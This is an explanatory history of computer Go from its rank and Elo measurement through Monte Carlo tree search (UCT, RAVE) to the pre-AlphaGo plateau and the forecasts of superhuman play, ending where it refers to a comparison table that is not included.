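# Computer Go's leap from strong amateur to superhuman play, 2015 to 2017

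## Go, its ranks, and how a jump in playing strength is measured

Go is a two-player board game that arose in China more than 2,500 years ago. About 20 million people play it today, most of them in East Asia, where the best players are professionals. In early 2015 the strongest Go programs played like strong amateurs. By the end of 2017 the AlphaGo programs of DeepMind, Google's London AI company, had beaten the world's best players. Another version, AlphaGo Zero, had overtaken those programs without studying any human games.

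In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and Black starts. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole chain by filling its last liberty. Captured stones leave the board, but stones otherwise never move. A chain that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The ko rule forbids a player to recreate the position that stood before the opponent's last move. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind chose for its matches, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. White also receives a fixed compensation for moving second, called komi, which DeepMind set at 7.5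 points, with the half point ruling out draws.

### Why the game was hard for programs

Both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer could in principle find it by working through every continuation. There are about b^d of these, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a typical game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. This makes roughly 10^123 sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. No computer can search that many sequences in either game, so size alone does not explain why a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997 while none beat a Go professional on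 even terms until 2015.

The other obstacle was scoring an unfinished game. A chess program looks some moves ahead, stops, and estimates who stands better with a formula that starts from a count of the pieces. The same method produced superhuman play in checkers and Othello, but Silver and colleagues recall that researchers thought it intractable in Go. All stones are alike and most stay on the board, so counting them in the middle of a game reveals little. The result depends on which groups will survive and which loosely enclosed areas will hold as territory, and a stone on the far side of the board may decide that a hundred moves later. Professionals judge this by eye, and nobody had managed to write their judgement down as a formula.

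### Ranks and handicap stones

A newcomer to Go starts at around 30 kyu and moves down in number to 1 kyu while improving. Next come the amateur dan ranks, which run from 1 dan up to 7 dan in most countries and to 9 dan on some online servers. Professionals have a separate ladder from 1 dan to 9 dan. Players abbreviate kyu, amateur dan and professional dan ranks as k, d and p, as in 5k, 3d and 9p.

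The difference between two players' amateur ranks sets the handicap that should let each win about half the games. A 3-dan player gives a 1-dan player two handicap stones, which Black, the weaker player, places on the board before White's first move. For a gap of one rank, Black moves first and White forgoes komi. By the usual convention, a handicap of n stones offsets a gap of n − ½ ranks. DeepMind instead kept the 7.5 komi in its test games, so a four-stone handicap there amounted to three free moves.

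Handicap games made it possible to measure programs that would have lost every even game against a good player. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a web page that plots public games between humans and programs from 1989 on, gives an example from the end of 1997. Three Taiwanese trainee professionals, listed there as amateur 6 dan, each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. Two of them lost and one won. Eleven ranks below 6 dan is 6 kyu, so Handtalk played at about 6 kyu. This conversion assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level and that ranks from different countries and servers are equal, although a 2-kyu player in one country may be a 5-kyu player in another.

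Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ranks. The gap from 1p to 9p is two or three handicap stones, so one professional rank is worth a quarter to a third of a stone. One reason is that national bodies award professional ranks through qualifying tournaments, as the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* explains, and no handicap defines the steps. Strong players are also more consistent, so a small difference in skill decides more of their games. In the rating system that the European Go Federation adopted in 1998, which the European Go Database documents, a 20-kyu player should win about 38% of even games against someone one grade stronger, while a 7-dan amateur should win 19%. The same system puts amateur grades 100 points apart and professional grades 30 points apart.

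A program as strong as the top amateurs is only a few stones weaker than the best human players, but each stone of improvement means many more wins.

### The Elo scale

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns game results into numbers. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. With a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, or about three wins in four games. With a lead of 230 points the exponent is −0.575, 10^−0.575 is 0.266, and 1/1.266 is 0.79. Silver and colleagues equate this 79% with an advantage of one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server whose ranks are the main record of program strength before AlphaGo. (The formula in their paper has the natural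 exponential where the 10 should stand. Read literally, it would give 64% for 230 points.)

Equating 230 points with one rank is only a rough approximation. KGS's *Rating System Math*, the page that DeepMind's team cited for it, uses a curve of the same shape with ranks in place of ratings, but the curve's steepness changes with the players' strength. The page also says that the effect of handicap stones is probably not linear beyond the first few. François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) collects widely differing estimates of how many Elo points a stone is worth.

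| Players | Elo points per rank or stone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu on KGS | 148 | KGS formula |
| 2 dan and above on KGS | 226 | KGS formula |
| Programs at about 2 to 6 dan | 153 | DeepMind's handicap games |
| Programs at about 6 to 10 dan | 187 | DeepMind's handicap games |
| Professionals | 302 | Effect of komi on results |

The two figures from handicap games come from DeepMind's own tournament. Pachi, an open-source program, had a rating of 1,298 in even games and 1,756 when it received four stones. Dividing the 458-point difference by three free moves gives 153 points per stone. Labelle concludes that the value of a stone rises with playing strength and criticises systems that hold it constant. He calls the professional figure a bold extrapolation. The spread affects claims about AlphaGo's strength, because a lead of 1,000 Elo points is 4.3 ranks at 230 points a rank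 and 6.5 ranks at 153.

Human and program ratings also need a common anchor. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to European champion Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 points and linked him to the programs through his ten games against AlphaGo, ignoring differences in thinking time. Comparisons between programs and people on that scale therefore rest on ten games, while those between programs rest on hundreds.

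### Measuring a jump in years

Whether a program leapt ahead depends on how fast its predecessors were improving. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology by a group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point is clearly outside it.

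The calculation is

size = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old record.

In the group's example, the old record is 600 units, progress has run at two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once shows no discontinuity.

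The thresholds are hard to meet. In chess, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the Elo rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. It did find at least one such jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress, which the researcher has to choose. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researcher decides which stretch of history counts as the trend, usually treats it as linear or exponential, and takes the average progress between its first and last points. Measured against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s far larger than any earlier ship, was a discontinuity of about 400 years. Ship sizes had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and against that curve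 the discontinuity is 11 or 13 years.

In Go, the size of a jump also depends on whether it is measured in ranks or Elo points. Suppose programs had been gaining one rank a year at a level where a rank is worth 150 Elo points. Two years after the last record, a new program arrives six ranks higher, at a level where a rank is worth 225 points. Measured in ranks, this is six years of progress in two, a discontinuity of four years. Measured in Elo, the gain is 1,350 points, which would have taken nine years at the earlier rate of 150 a year, so the discontinuity is seven years. These numbers are invented, but the difference in Elo per rank is close to the one KGS builds into its formula, and it will always make a jump near the top of the scale look larger in Elo than in ranks.

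The first win over a champion is the measure newspapers prefer, and it exaggerates a jump in strength the most. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo's 4–1 victory in March 2016 over Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, as "a decade ahead of its time". That phrase compares the win with people's forecasts, since a first win has no earlier rate of progress. Such a milestone can also arrive suddenly while the skill behind it grows steadily. Ordinary improvement of two ranks or so, from 200 rating points below the champion to 200 above, raises a program's chance of winning a best-of-five match from about 9% to 91%. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the same pattern in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the ocean until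 one had the range to get across, and the record then rose about fourfold in a day.

Hardware complicates all of these measures. The public games behind the graph of program strength come from events including a 2014 competition on dual-core laptops and AlphaGo's October 2015 match, for which DeepMind used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In DeepMind's tournament, the same AlphaGo program was rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on that cluster, so the extra machines added 250 points, more than a rank by DeepMind's own conversion. Isolating better programming requires tracking the best play on a fixed computer rather than the best play anyone has achieved. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts' request for something close to this, a study of Go programs in Elo terms, "adjusted for hardware".

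### Superhuman play

A program is superhuman at Go if it reliably beats the best human players in even games under normal match conditions, so beating a professional is not enough. After DeepMind announced its win over the professional Fan Hui, the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) quoted an expert who still ranked IBM's Deep Blue higher in absolute terms, because it had beaten the best chess player in the world. The expert thought superhuman Go was now "within reach".

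Writers on AI apply the word "superhuman" to AlphaGo inconsistently. *Position* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, proposed a scale on which a superhuman system outperforms every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that scale and places AlphaGo one level below superhuman, among systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It reserves the top level for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists AlphaGo as superhuman in its one domain. The inconsistency arises partly because the name AlphaGo covers programs of very different strength.

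Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence, since an equal opponent would win all three one time in eight. But the version DeepMind revealed in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version had more than an 11% chance of winning each game against Ke Jie, the October version would beat him more than half the time. This assumes that odds between programs carry over to human opponents, and winning more than half the time is a weaker standard than winning reliably. However, a player with an 11% chance per game would win three in a row only about once in 750 attempts, so the May version's chance was probably well above 11%.

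By the same account, programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner level to that point, so progress in Go looks slow at first and fast at the end. How far did the AlphaGo programs depart from the earlier trend in computer Go? How much of their gain came from new algorithms, from hardware, and from an unusually large effort directed at one game?

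## Monte Carlo tree search brings programs to amateur dan level, 2006–2012

In 1968 Albert Zobrist, an American graduate student, wrote the first program that could play a complete game of Go. It could beat only beginners. For almost forty years, programmers mostly followed the same approach of writing down what Go players know and having the machine apply it. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013), a typical program matched the board against several thousand hand-made patterns, estimated how far each side's influence spread from its stones, and read out captures with small specialised searches. It looked only a few moves ahead on the board as a whole.

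The Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered prizes for programs that could beat trainee professionals at decreasing handicaps. According to the match list on computer-go.info, Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991 and HandTalk the 11-stone prize in 1997. Nobody had won the nine-stone prize, worth 400,000 Taiwanese dollars, when the contest ended in 2000. In 2006 the strongest hand-written programs, among them The Many Faces of Go and the free GNU Go, were ranked about 5 or 6 kyu on KGS, hardly better than the 6 kyu implied by HandTalk's 1997 result.

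By then, adding patterns no longer helped much. A pattern covers a small area, and the right move there often depends on stones outside it. Players learn to avoid the "empty triangle", an L of three stones around an empty point, because it wastes a stone, but Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which it is the only move that kills the opponent's group. A program has to search to find such exceptions, and Go programmers lacked a way to judge the positions where a search stops. Faster processors therefore made little difference between about 2000 and 2006, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Fixed rules also made a program's mistakes repeatable. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, played many games against the commercial version of HandTalk to learn its weaknesses, and in 1998 he beat it after giving it a handicap of at least 17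 stones.

### From random games to a search tree

A finished board is easy to score, so a program can judge an unfinished position by playing the game out. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann's program Gobble played many random games from the current position to the end and preferred the moves that did best. Averaging over random trials is called a Monte Carlo method, and Go programmers call each simulated game a rollout. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, put Gobble at around 25 kyu. It was much weaker than the hand-written programs of its day, and for several years few people pursued the idea.

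Random games can mislead a program because the simulated opponent plays badly. Suppose Black makes a threat that White can answer in only one way out of 200, and that Black loses if White finds the answer. Random play finds it on average once in 200 games, so the threat appears to win more than 99% of the time. Running more random games makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

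Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) corrects this by remembering the first few moves of each simulated game. The program keeps a tree of positions, starting with the current one, and records how often it has visited each position and how those games ended. It then repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Selection: starting at the current position, it follows moves already in the tree, favouring those that have done well for the side to play.
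2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Rollout: from there it plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game is over.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the record of every position in the tree that the game passed through.

In the example of Black's threat, White's one good answer soon has a better record than the other 199, so the program selects it more and more often, and the threat's average result falls towards its true value. The tree grows deeper along good lines of play than elsewhere. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated most often.

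Rémi Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) introduced the method to Go in a program called Crazy Stone. It had precursors. Chang, Fu and Marcus had proposed a similar algorithm for general planning problems, and Bruno Bouzy had grown trees for Go by discarding the worst-looking moves at each stage. Under Bouzy's scheme a good move that started with a few unlucky games was gone for good. Crazy Stone kept every move and chose among them at random, with weights that approximated each move's chance of being better than the current favourite:

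u_i = exp(−2.4 · (μ_0 − μ_i) / √(2(σ_0² + σ_i²))) + ε_i

Here μ_0 and μ_i are the estimated values of the favourite and of move i, and the σ² terms measure the uncertainty of those estimates. The small constant ε_i keeps every move's chance above zero.

Coulom also had to decide what value a position should pass up the tree. In theory it is the value of the best move, but with few simulations, the move that looks best usually owes its high estimate to luck. He compared estimates from 1,500 positions on the small 9 × 9 board with the estimates after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the best move's value was 37 points too high on average, while the average of all games was only 3 points too low. After 262,144 simulations, the best move's value was slightly more accurate than the average. Crazy Stone therefore shifted gradually from the average to the best move's value as the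 number of simulations grew. Most later programs used the average, which Gelly and Silver call the most robust choice.

Crazy Stone won a 9 × 9 tournament on KGS, though Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main reasons. In 100-game matches against GNU Go, which used about 22 seconds a game, it won 25% with four minutes a game and 36% with sixteen. Crazy Stone was still the weaker program even with more than forty times as long to think. But it played better with more time, whereas Go programmers had for years been unable to turn computing power into strength. Coulom did not expect the method to carry over directly to the full board, writing that a global tree search there "does not seem reasonable".

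### The UCT rule

In the same year Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, gave the selection step a simpler rule with a mathematical guarantee. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may miss a better one that started badly, and a gambler who keeps trying them all wastes money on poor ones. A known solution, called UCB1, is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average and play the machine with the highest total. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it at every position in the tree and named the result UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In the form that Gelly and Silver give, the program selects the move with the highest

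Q + c · √(ln N / n),

where Q is the share of simulations that the move has won for the side to play, n is the number of simulations that tried it, N is the number that passed through the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. Move A has won 50 of its 80 simulations and move B 10 of its 20. A scores 0.625 + √(4.605/80) = 0.865, and B scores 0.5 + √(4.605/20) = 0.980. The program tries B next, despite its poorer record, because 20 simulations give only a rough estimate of its strength. If B keeps winning half its simulations, its bonus shrinks, and after about 15 more visits A has the higher score again.

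The logarithm in the bonus comes from a bound on the chance that a slot machine's true average lies above its score. With fixed odds and c equal to √2, that chance is at most 1 in N⁴. In a tree, the odds change as the search revises its play below each move. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, if the constant is large enough, the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root still falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

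The proof does little to show how well UCT plays Go in the time a game allows. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on artificial game trees and on a sailing problem. In the game trees, it needed on the order of b^(d/2) simulations to find the right move, with b moves per position and d moves per game. Alpha-beta, the standard search of chess programs, needed about as many. With the same scaling and the usual figures for Go, 250 moves per position and 150 per game, UCT would need about 10^180 simulations. To play well, actual programs had to find good moves long before the guarantee applied.

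### What made the search strong

*Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* (2006), by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud, introduced MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. MoGo counted only wins and losses, whereas Crazy Stone had averaged final scores. With purely random rollouts on the 9 × 9 board, MoGo won 26% of its games against GNU Go at five seconds a move and 52% at sixty.

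Better simulations helped more than extra time. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, by Wang and Gelly, describes the rules that replaced purely random moves in MoGo's simulations. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture stones, MoGo tried to save them. Otherwise it checked the eight points around that move for a few simple 3 × 3 patterns, such as a cut between two enemy stones. If it found none, it looked for any capture, and if there was none, it played at random. With 70,000 simulations a move, these rules raised its win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. When the developers applied the same patterns all over the board, the simulations became less accurate. They concluded that the rules helped because they produced plausible sequences of move and reply.

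Stronger rollouts did not always make a stronger program. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review of the method, explains that a rollout policy with too little randomness repeats the same mistakes in every simulation, so the mistakes no longer average out. Errors that favour Black and White equally do less harm than rarer errors that all favour one side. Shih-Chieh Huang's program Erica, which won the 2010 Computer Olympiad, used rollouts tuned for this balance.

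Learned patterns made MCTS competitive on the full 19 × 19 board. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), Coulom treated each move in a human game as a victory of that move's features over those of every other legal move, and gave the features ratings like those of players. From only 652 games, the method learned to predict 34.9% of moves. His program, Crazy Stone, used small patterns in its rollouts and 17,000 larger ones to decide which moves to search first. With these patterns, it drew level with the best hand-written programs on 19 × 19.

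Another refinement got more information out of each simulation. Basic MCTS credits a result only to the move played in each position of the tree, so a position with 300 legal moves needs thousands of games before the records mean much. Brügmann's "all moves as first" shortcut, which Gobble had used, also credits every later move by the same player as if it had come first. This gives nearly every point on the board a record after a handful of games, at the price of ignoring the order of play. Gelly and Silver, in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), built the shortcut into the tree. Their method, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), mixes the two records:

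value = (1 − β) · Q + β · Q_AMAF, with β = √(k / (3N + k)).

Q_AMAF is the all-moves-as-first average, and k is the number of visits at which both averages have equal weight. If k is 1,000, Q_AMAF has all the weight at first, half after 1,000 visits and a fifth after 8,000. In matches of 2,300 games on the 9 × 9 board, with 3,000 simulations a move, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24% to between 50% and 60%. RAVE can mislead a program when a move works only if played immediately. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position where the program Fuego missed the only winning move because that move was bad in most of the simulations that played it later.

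RAVE also made the exploration bonus in UCT largely unnecessary. In Wang and Gelly's early tests, cutting the bonus to a twentieth of its normal size reduced MoGo's win rate from about 40% to 3%. But *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reports that once MoGo used RAVE, it played best with no bonus at all (c = 0), probably because moves kept collecting evidence even when the program did not select them. Couëtoux and colleagues conclude that the slot-machine mathematics was not fundamental to success on large problems, and that Go knowledge in the rollouts and the tree mattered much more. By 2013 every strong program depended on hand-written Go expertise, as programs had in the 1990s, but now used it to guide a search that could overrule it.

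The other source of strength was running the search on many processors. On a single machine, all processors can share one tree. To keep them from following the same line, a program can record a temporary loss for each move under examination, which steers the others toward different moves. Machines in a cluster cannot share memory fast enough for this, so each copy of MoGo built its own tree, and the copies exchanged statistics about the most-visited positions about three times a second.

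Extra simulations brought smaller and smaller gains. Couëtoux and colleagues report how often MoGo won on the full board against a copy of itself with half as many simulations. The Elo figures are calculated from those win rates.

| Simulations of the weaker copy | Win rate of the copy with twice as many | Elo gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
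| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

Parallel search uses its simulations less efficiently than search on a single processor, because simulations running at the same time can't use each other's results. A supercomputer could therefore add less to a program's strength than its number of processors suggests.

### Matches against professionals

MCTS programs first beat professionals on the 9 × 9 board. MoGo won a ten-minute game against Guo Juan 5p in 2007, and in August 2009 the open-source program Fuego became the first to beat a 9-dan professional, Zhou Junxun, in an even game. On the full board, programs still needed handicaps. This selection of matches from computer-go.info includes defeats.

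| Date | Program and hardware | Professional | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo, supercomputer | Kim Myungwan 8p | 9 stones | Won |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Aoba Kaori 4p | 8 stones | Won |
| September 2008 | MoGo, 800 cores | Kim Myungwan 8p | 7 stones | Lost both games |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Aoba Kaori 4p | 7 stones | Won |
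| February 2009 | MoGo, 640 cores | Zhou Junxun 9p | 7 stones | Won one of four |
| May 2011 | Pachi, 40 cores | Zhou Junxun 9p | 7 stones | Won |
| August 2011 | Zen, 26 cores | Hayashi Kozo 6p | 5 stones | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen, 22 cores | Takemiya Masaki 9p | 5 stones, then 4 | Won both games |
| June 2012 | Zen, hardware not listed | Joanne Missingham 6p | 4 stones | Lost |
| June 2012 | Zen, hardware not listed | Zhou Junxun 9p | 4 stones | Won |
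| March 2013 | Crazy Stone, hardware not listed | Ishida Yoshio 9p | 4 stones | Won |
| March 2013 | Zen, hardware not listed | Ishida Yoshio 9p | 4 stones | Lost |

MoGo beat Kim at the US Go Congress on 7 August 2008, the first win by a program against a professional on the full board. The size of its computer is uncertain. The match list gives 800 four-core nodes, or 3,200 cores, but *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* mentions 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens. The figure of 800 cores is more likely, because the match list also gives 200 four-core nodes, or 800 cores, for the rematch six weeks later.

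Hardware explains little of the progress in these matches. Crazy Stone first beat Aoba a month after MoGo beat Kim. If a professional rank is worth a third of a stone, the two wins imply nearly the same playing strength, about 1 kyu, though Crazy Stone had only eight cores. Single games are weak evidence, but the comparison over time supports the same conclusion. In 2009 MoGo, running on 640 cores with a seven-stone handicap, won one game in four against a 9-dan professional. Three years later Zen beat another 9-dan professional using 22 cores and a four-stone handicap. Processors had improved in the meantime, but not enough to offset a 29-fold difference in cores, so most of the three-stone improvement probably came from better programs.

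Zen beat Takemiya, a former world champion, by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and by 20 points with a four-stone handicap, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Takemiya said afterwards, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." The association says it is unclear how seriously professionals took such exhibition games.

Results from even (no-handicap) games against amateurs support the handicap results. At the end of 2010 John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 or 2 dan, won a $1,000 bet by beating The Many Faces of Go, which had been rewritten to use MCTS, in four straight games. He repeated the challenge in January 2012 against Zen, which ran on a twelve-core machine, and lost 3–1. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* put Zen at 4 dan on the KGS server, where ranks come from even games against many opponents. That rank was within the top 5%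 of about 30,000 ranked players. By November 2013 a version of Zen held a stable 6-dan rank there. Couëtoux and colleagues judged that the best programs were still about four stones weaker than a top professional.

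## Slower progress and the forecasts made before AlphaGo, 2012–2015

Zen, the strongest program of these years, gained five ranks on KGS between 2009 and March 2012, and then none for almost four years.

| Date | Highest KGS rank held by a program | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan | Zen |
| August 2010 | 3 dan | Zen |
| June 2011 | 5 dan | Zen on six PCs, fast games |
| March 2012 | 6 dan | Zen, fast games |
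| 2013 | 6 dan | Zen, a stable rank by November |
| 2014 | 6 dan | No program reached 7 dan |
| 2015 | 6 dan | No program reached 7 dan |
| 28 January 2016 | 7 dan | New version of Zen, reportedly with a neural network |

Most of these dates come from members of the Go forum Life in 19x19. In June 2011 yoyoma reported in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that a version of Zen running on 26 processor cores was holding 5 dan. Its only thinking time was nine periods of 15 seconds, and yoyoma estimated that programs were about one stone weaker in longer games. The next report, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), put the same account at 6 dan, where it soon had won 62% of 58 rated games. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives lower ranks, 4 dan for 2011 and 5 dan for early 2012, which is about Zen's rank in slower games.

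Handicap games against professionals suggest that computer Go then stalled. Zen beat Takemiya with four stones in March 2012, but by July 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional with only three. Crazy Stone lost to Cho Chikun with three stones in March 2015. A year earlier it had lost a four-game match to a German 6-dan amateur. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that programs had improved dramatically after the first Monte Carlo methods and more slowly since. Two of the three had helped build the program Fuego.

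The programs probably still improved, but by less than one rank in nearly four years, after gaining three in the previous 19 months. Zen had only just reached 6 dan in March 2012, so it could have gained most of a rank without being promoted. Promotion to 7 dan also depends on beating strong players, who are scarce on KGS. The programs were also useful to strong players. One commentator, who knew people who practised against Zen, thinks that by 2014 it could help even those preparing to qualify as professionals.

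Zen reached 7-dan a day after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. At first the rank was based mostly on handicap games against weaker players, but within three days Zen had beaten two 7-dan and two 8-dan players, at least one of them without having to give komi. Since this version reportedly used a neural network, its rank isn't evidence that programs relying on rollouts alone could have reached 7-dan.

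### What rollouts could not read

Rollouts misjudge a position when the result depends on one exact sequence that a competent player would always find.

A capturing race is the simplest case. A black chain and a white chain have surrounded each other, neither can make two eyes, and each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. Suppose Black's chain has six liberties, White's has five, and the chains share none. Black needs five moves to capture and White needs six. Even if White starts, Black's fifth move comes before White's sixth, so Black wins with correct play.

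In a random rollout, both players scatter stones over the board and hit these liberties only by accident. If the next hit is equally likely to come from either side, Black wins the race when at least five of the first ten hits are Black's. The chance of that is

½ + C(10,5)/2¹¹ = 0.5 + 252/2048 ≈ 0.62.

The rollouts therefore give Black a 62% chance in a race that Black cannot lose. If there are two such races in different corners and Black must win both to win the game, the estimate falls to 0.62², or about 39%. With three races, it falls to about 24%. Running more rollouts does not correct these estimates, which make a won game for Black look lost.

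The search tree can correct the error only if it reaches the end of the race. One race takes about ten moves, and at each one the program has to find the right move among a couple of hundred others. With two races the sequence is twice as long, and the players can switch between corners at any point. The tree stores results by whole-board position, so results for one corner don't carry over to a branch where the other corner differs. A human player reads each race once, counts the liberties and remembers the answer.

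Life-and-death positions cause the same trouble when a group is safe only if its owner answers each threat at one particular point. Shih-Chieh Huang, who wrote the Go program Erica, and Martin Müller studied such weaknesses in 2013, including positions with several fights at once. They found that a few of the best programs already handled most of the test positions inside the rollouts, but that the global search had difficulty solving them.

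Programmers could add rules to the rollouts for each kind of fight. Schaeffer and colleagues say their own work is heading in this direction, with rules much like MoGo's. Such rules help at the end of a race, when a chain is down to its last liberty, but not ten moves earlier. Longer rules also slow down every simulation. One contributor to yoyoma's 2012 thread found it hard to imagine such a program reaching strong professional level, and recalled a move by the Japanese champion Sakata whose purpose became clear only after a sequence of 21 moves.

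### Forecasts from 2007 to 2015

Forum members tended to expect the recent pace to continue. In a poll attached to *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), half of the 30 voters expected a 6-dan program in six to twelve months, and it took nine months. In March 2012, 22 of 27 voters expected a consistent 7-dan program within two years. That took at least three years and ten months, and nobody had chosen the three-to-five-year option.

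By 2015 the mood had reversed. In June, phillip1882's poll *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (2015) offered four answers, and 18 of 21 voters chose 2025 or later. The poll is a rough measure, since its earliest option was 2020 and members disagreed about which kind of 9 dan it meant. It closed on 3 October 2015, the month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. One participant wrote that the step from 6-dan amateur to 9-dan professional would need a new idea, and suggested that a neural network might propose a few moves for MCTS to choose between.

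People who worked on game programs disagreed much more. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, forecast in 2007 that a machine would reach world-champion strength in about ten years. His date was almost exactly right, but he favoured the alpha-beta search of chess programs and wrongly expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant role.

In August 2008, after MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap, Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, estimated how long it would take a program to match Kim without a handicap. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the original version. Hearn took that as half a stone, so a full stone would require two doublings, or four years of hardware progress. Kim thought eight stones would be a hard game, so Hearn multiplied eight by four to get 32 years. He thought better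 algorithms might shorten this by a decade, though ten years in total seemed more reasonable to him intuitively. The ten-year guess proved far more accurate than the calculation, which left out most of what programmers would improve.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. His prediction was very close, but the trend broke down the following year. The same extrapolation in mid-2015 would have given a date of about 2022, because programs had gained three ranks in the five years since August 2010 and still had four stones to go.

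The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also extrapolated from recent progress. It put the rate of improvement at about one dan a year and concluded that, if this continued, programs "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The rate is right as an average from 2009 to 2014, although all of the gain came before April 2012. But programs were only about four stones short of a top professional, a gap they would close in four years at one dan a year. An estimate of a decade would follow from treating the nine professional ranks as a full stone apart, although the gaps between them are much smaller.

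The best-known forecast is Rémi Coulom's. The journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added, "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought that ten years might be too optimistic. *Wired* published his report on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014).

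David Levy, a Scottish chess master who had won a famous bet against chess programmers, was even more pessimistic. In *The Games Computers Play*, written for HuffPost UK a month before the Lee Sedol match, he recalled telling anyone who would listen that a program would reach world-champion level around 2035. He had seen no way to make rapid progress because strong Go players could not explain their judgement to programmers. He said he was wrong because he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would work on Go.

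Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, made the most accurate forecast among the specialists who spoke in 2015. Asked at an AI conference early that year how long superhuman Go would take, he said five years at most. The person who asked him made the answer public only after AlphaGo's first win, and also reported that a gathering of game-AI specialists had agreed, at about the time of Bowling's forecast, that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

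The table compares the forecasts that gave a date with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. If superhuman play were dated to 2017 instead, each error would shift by a year.

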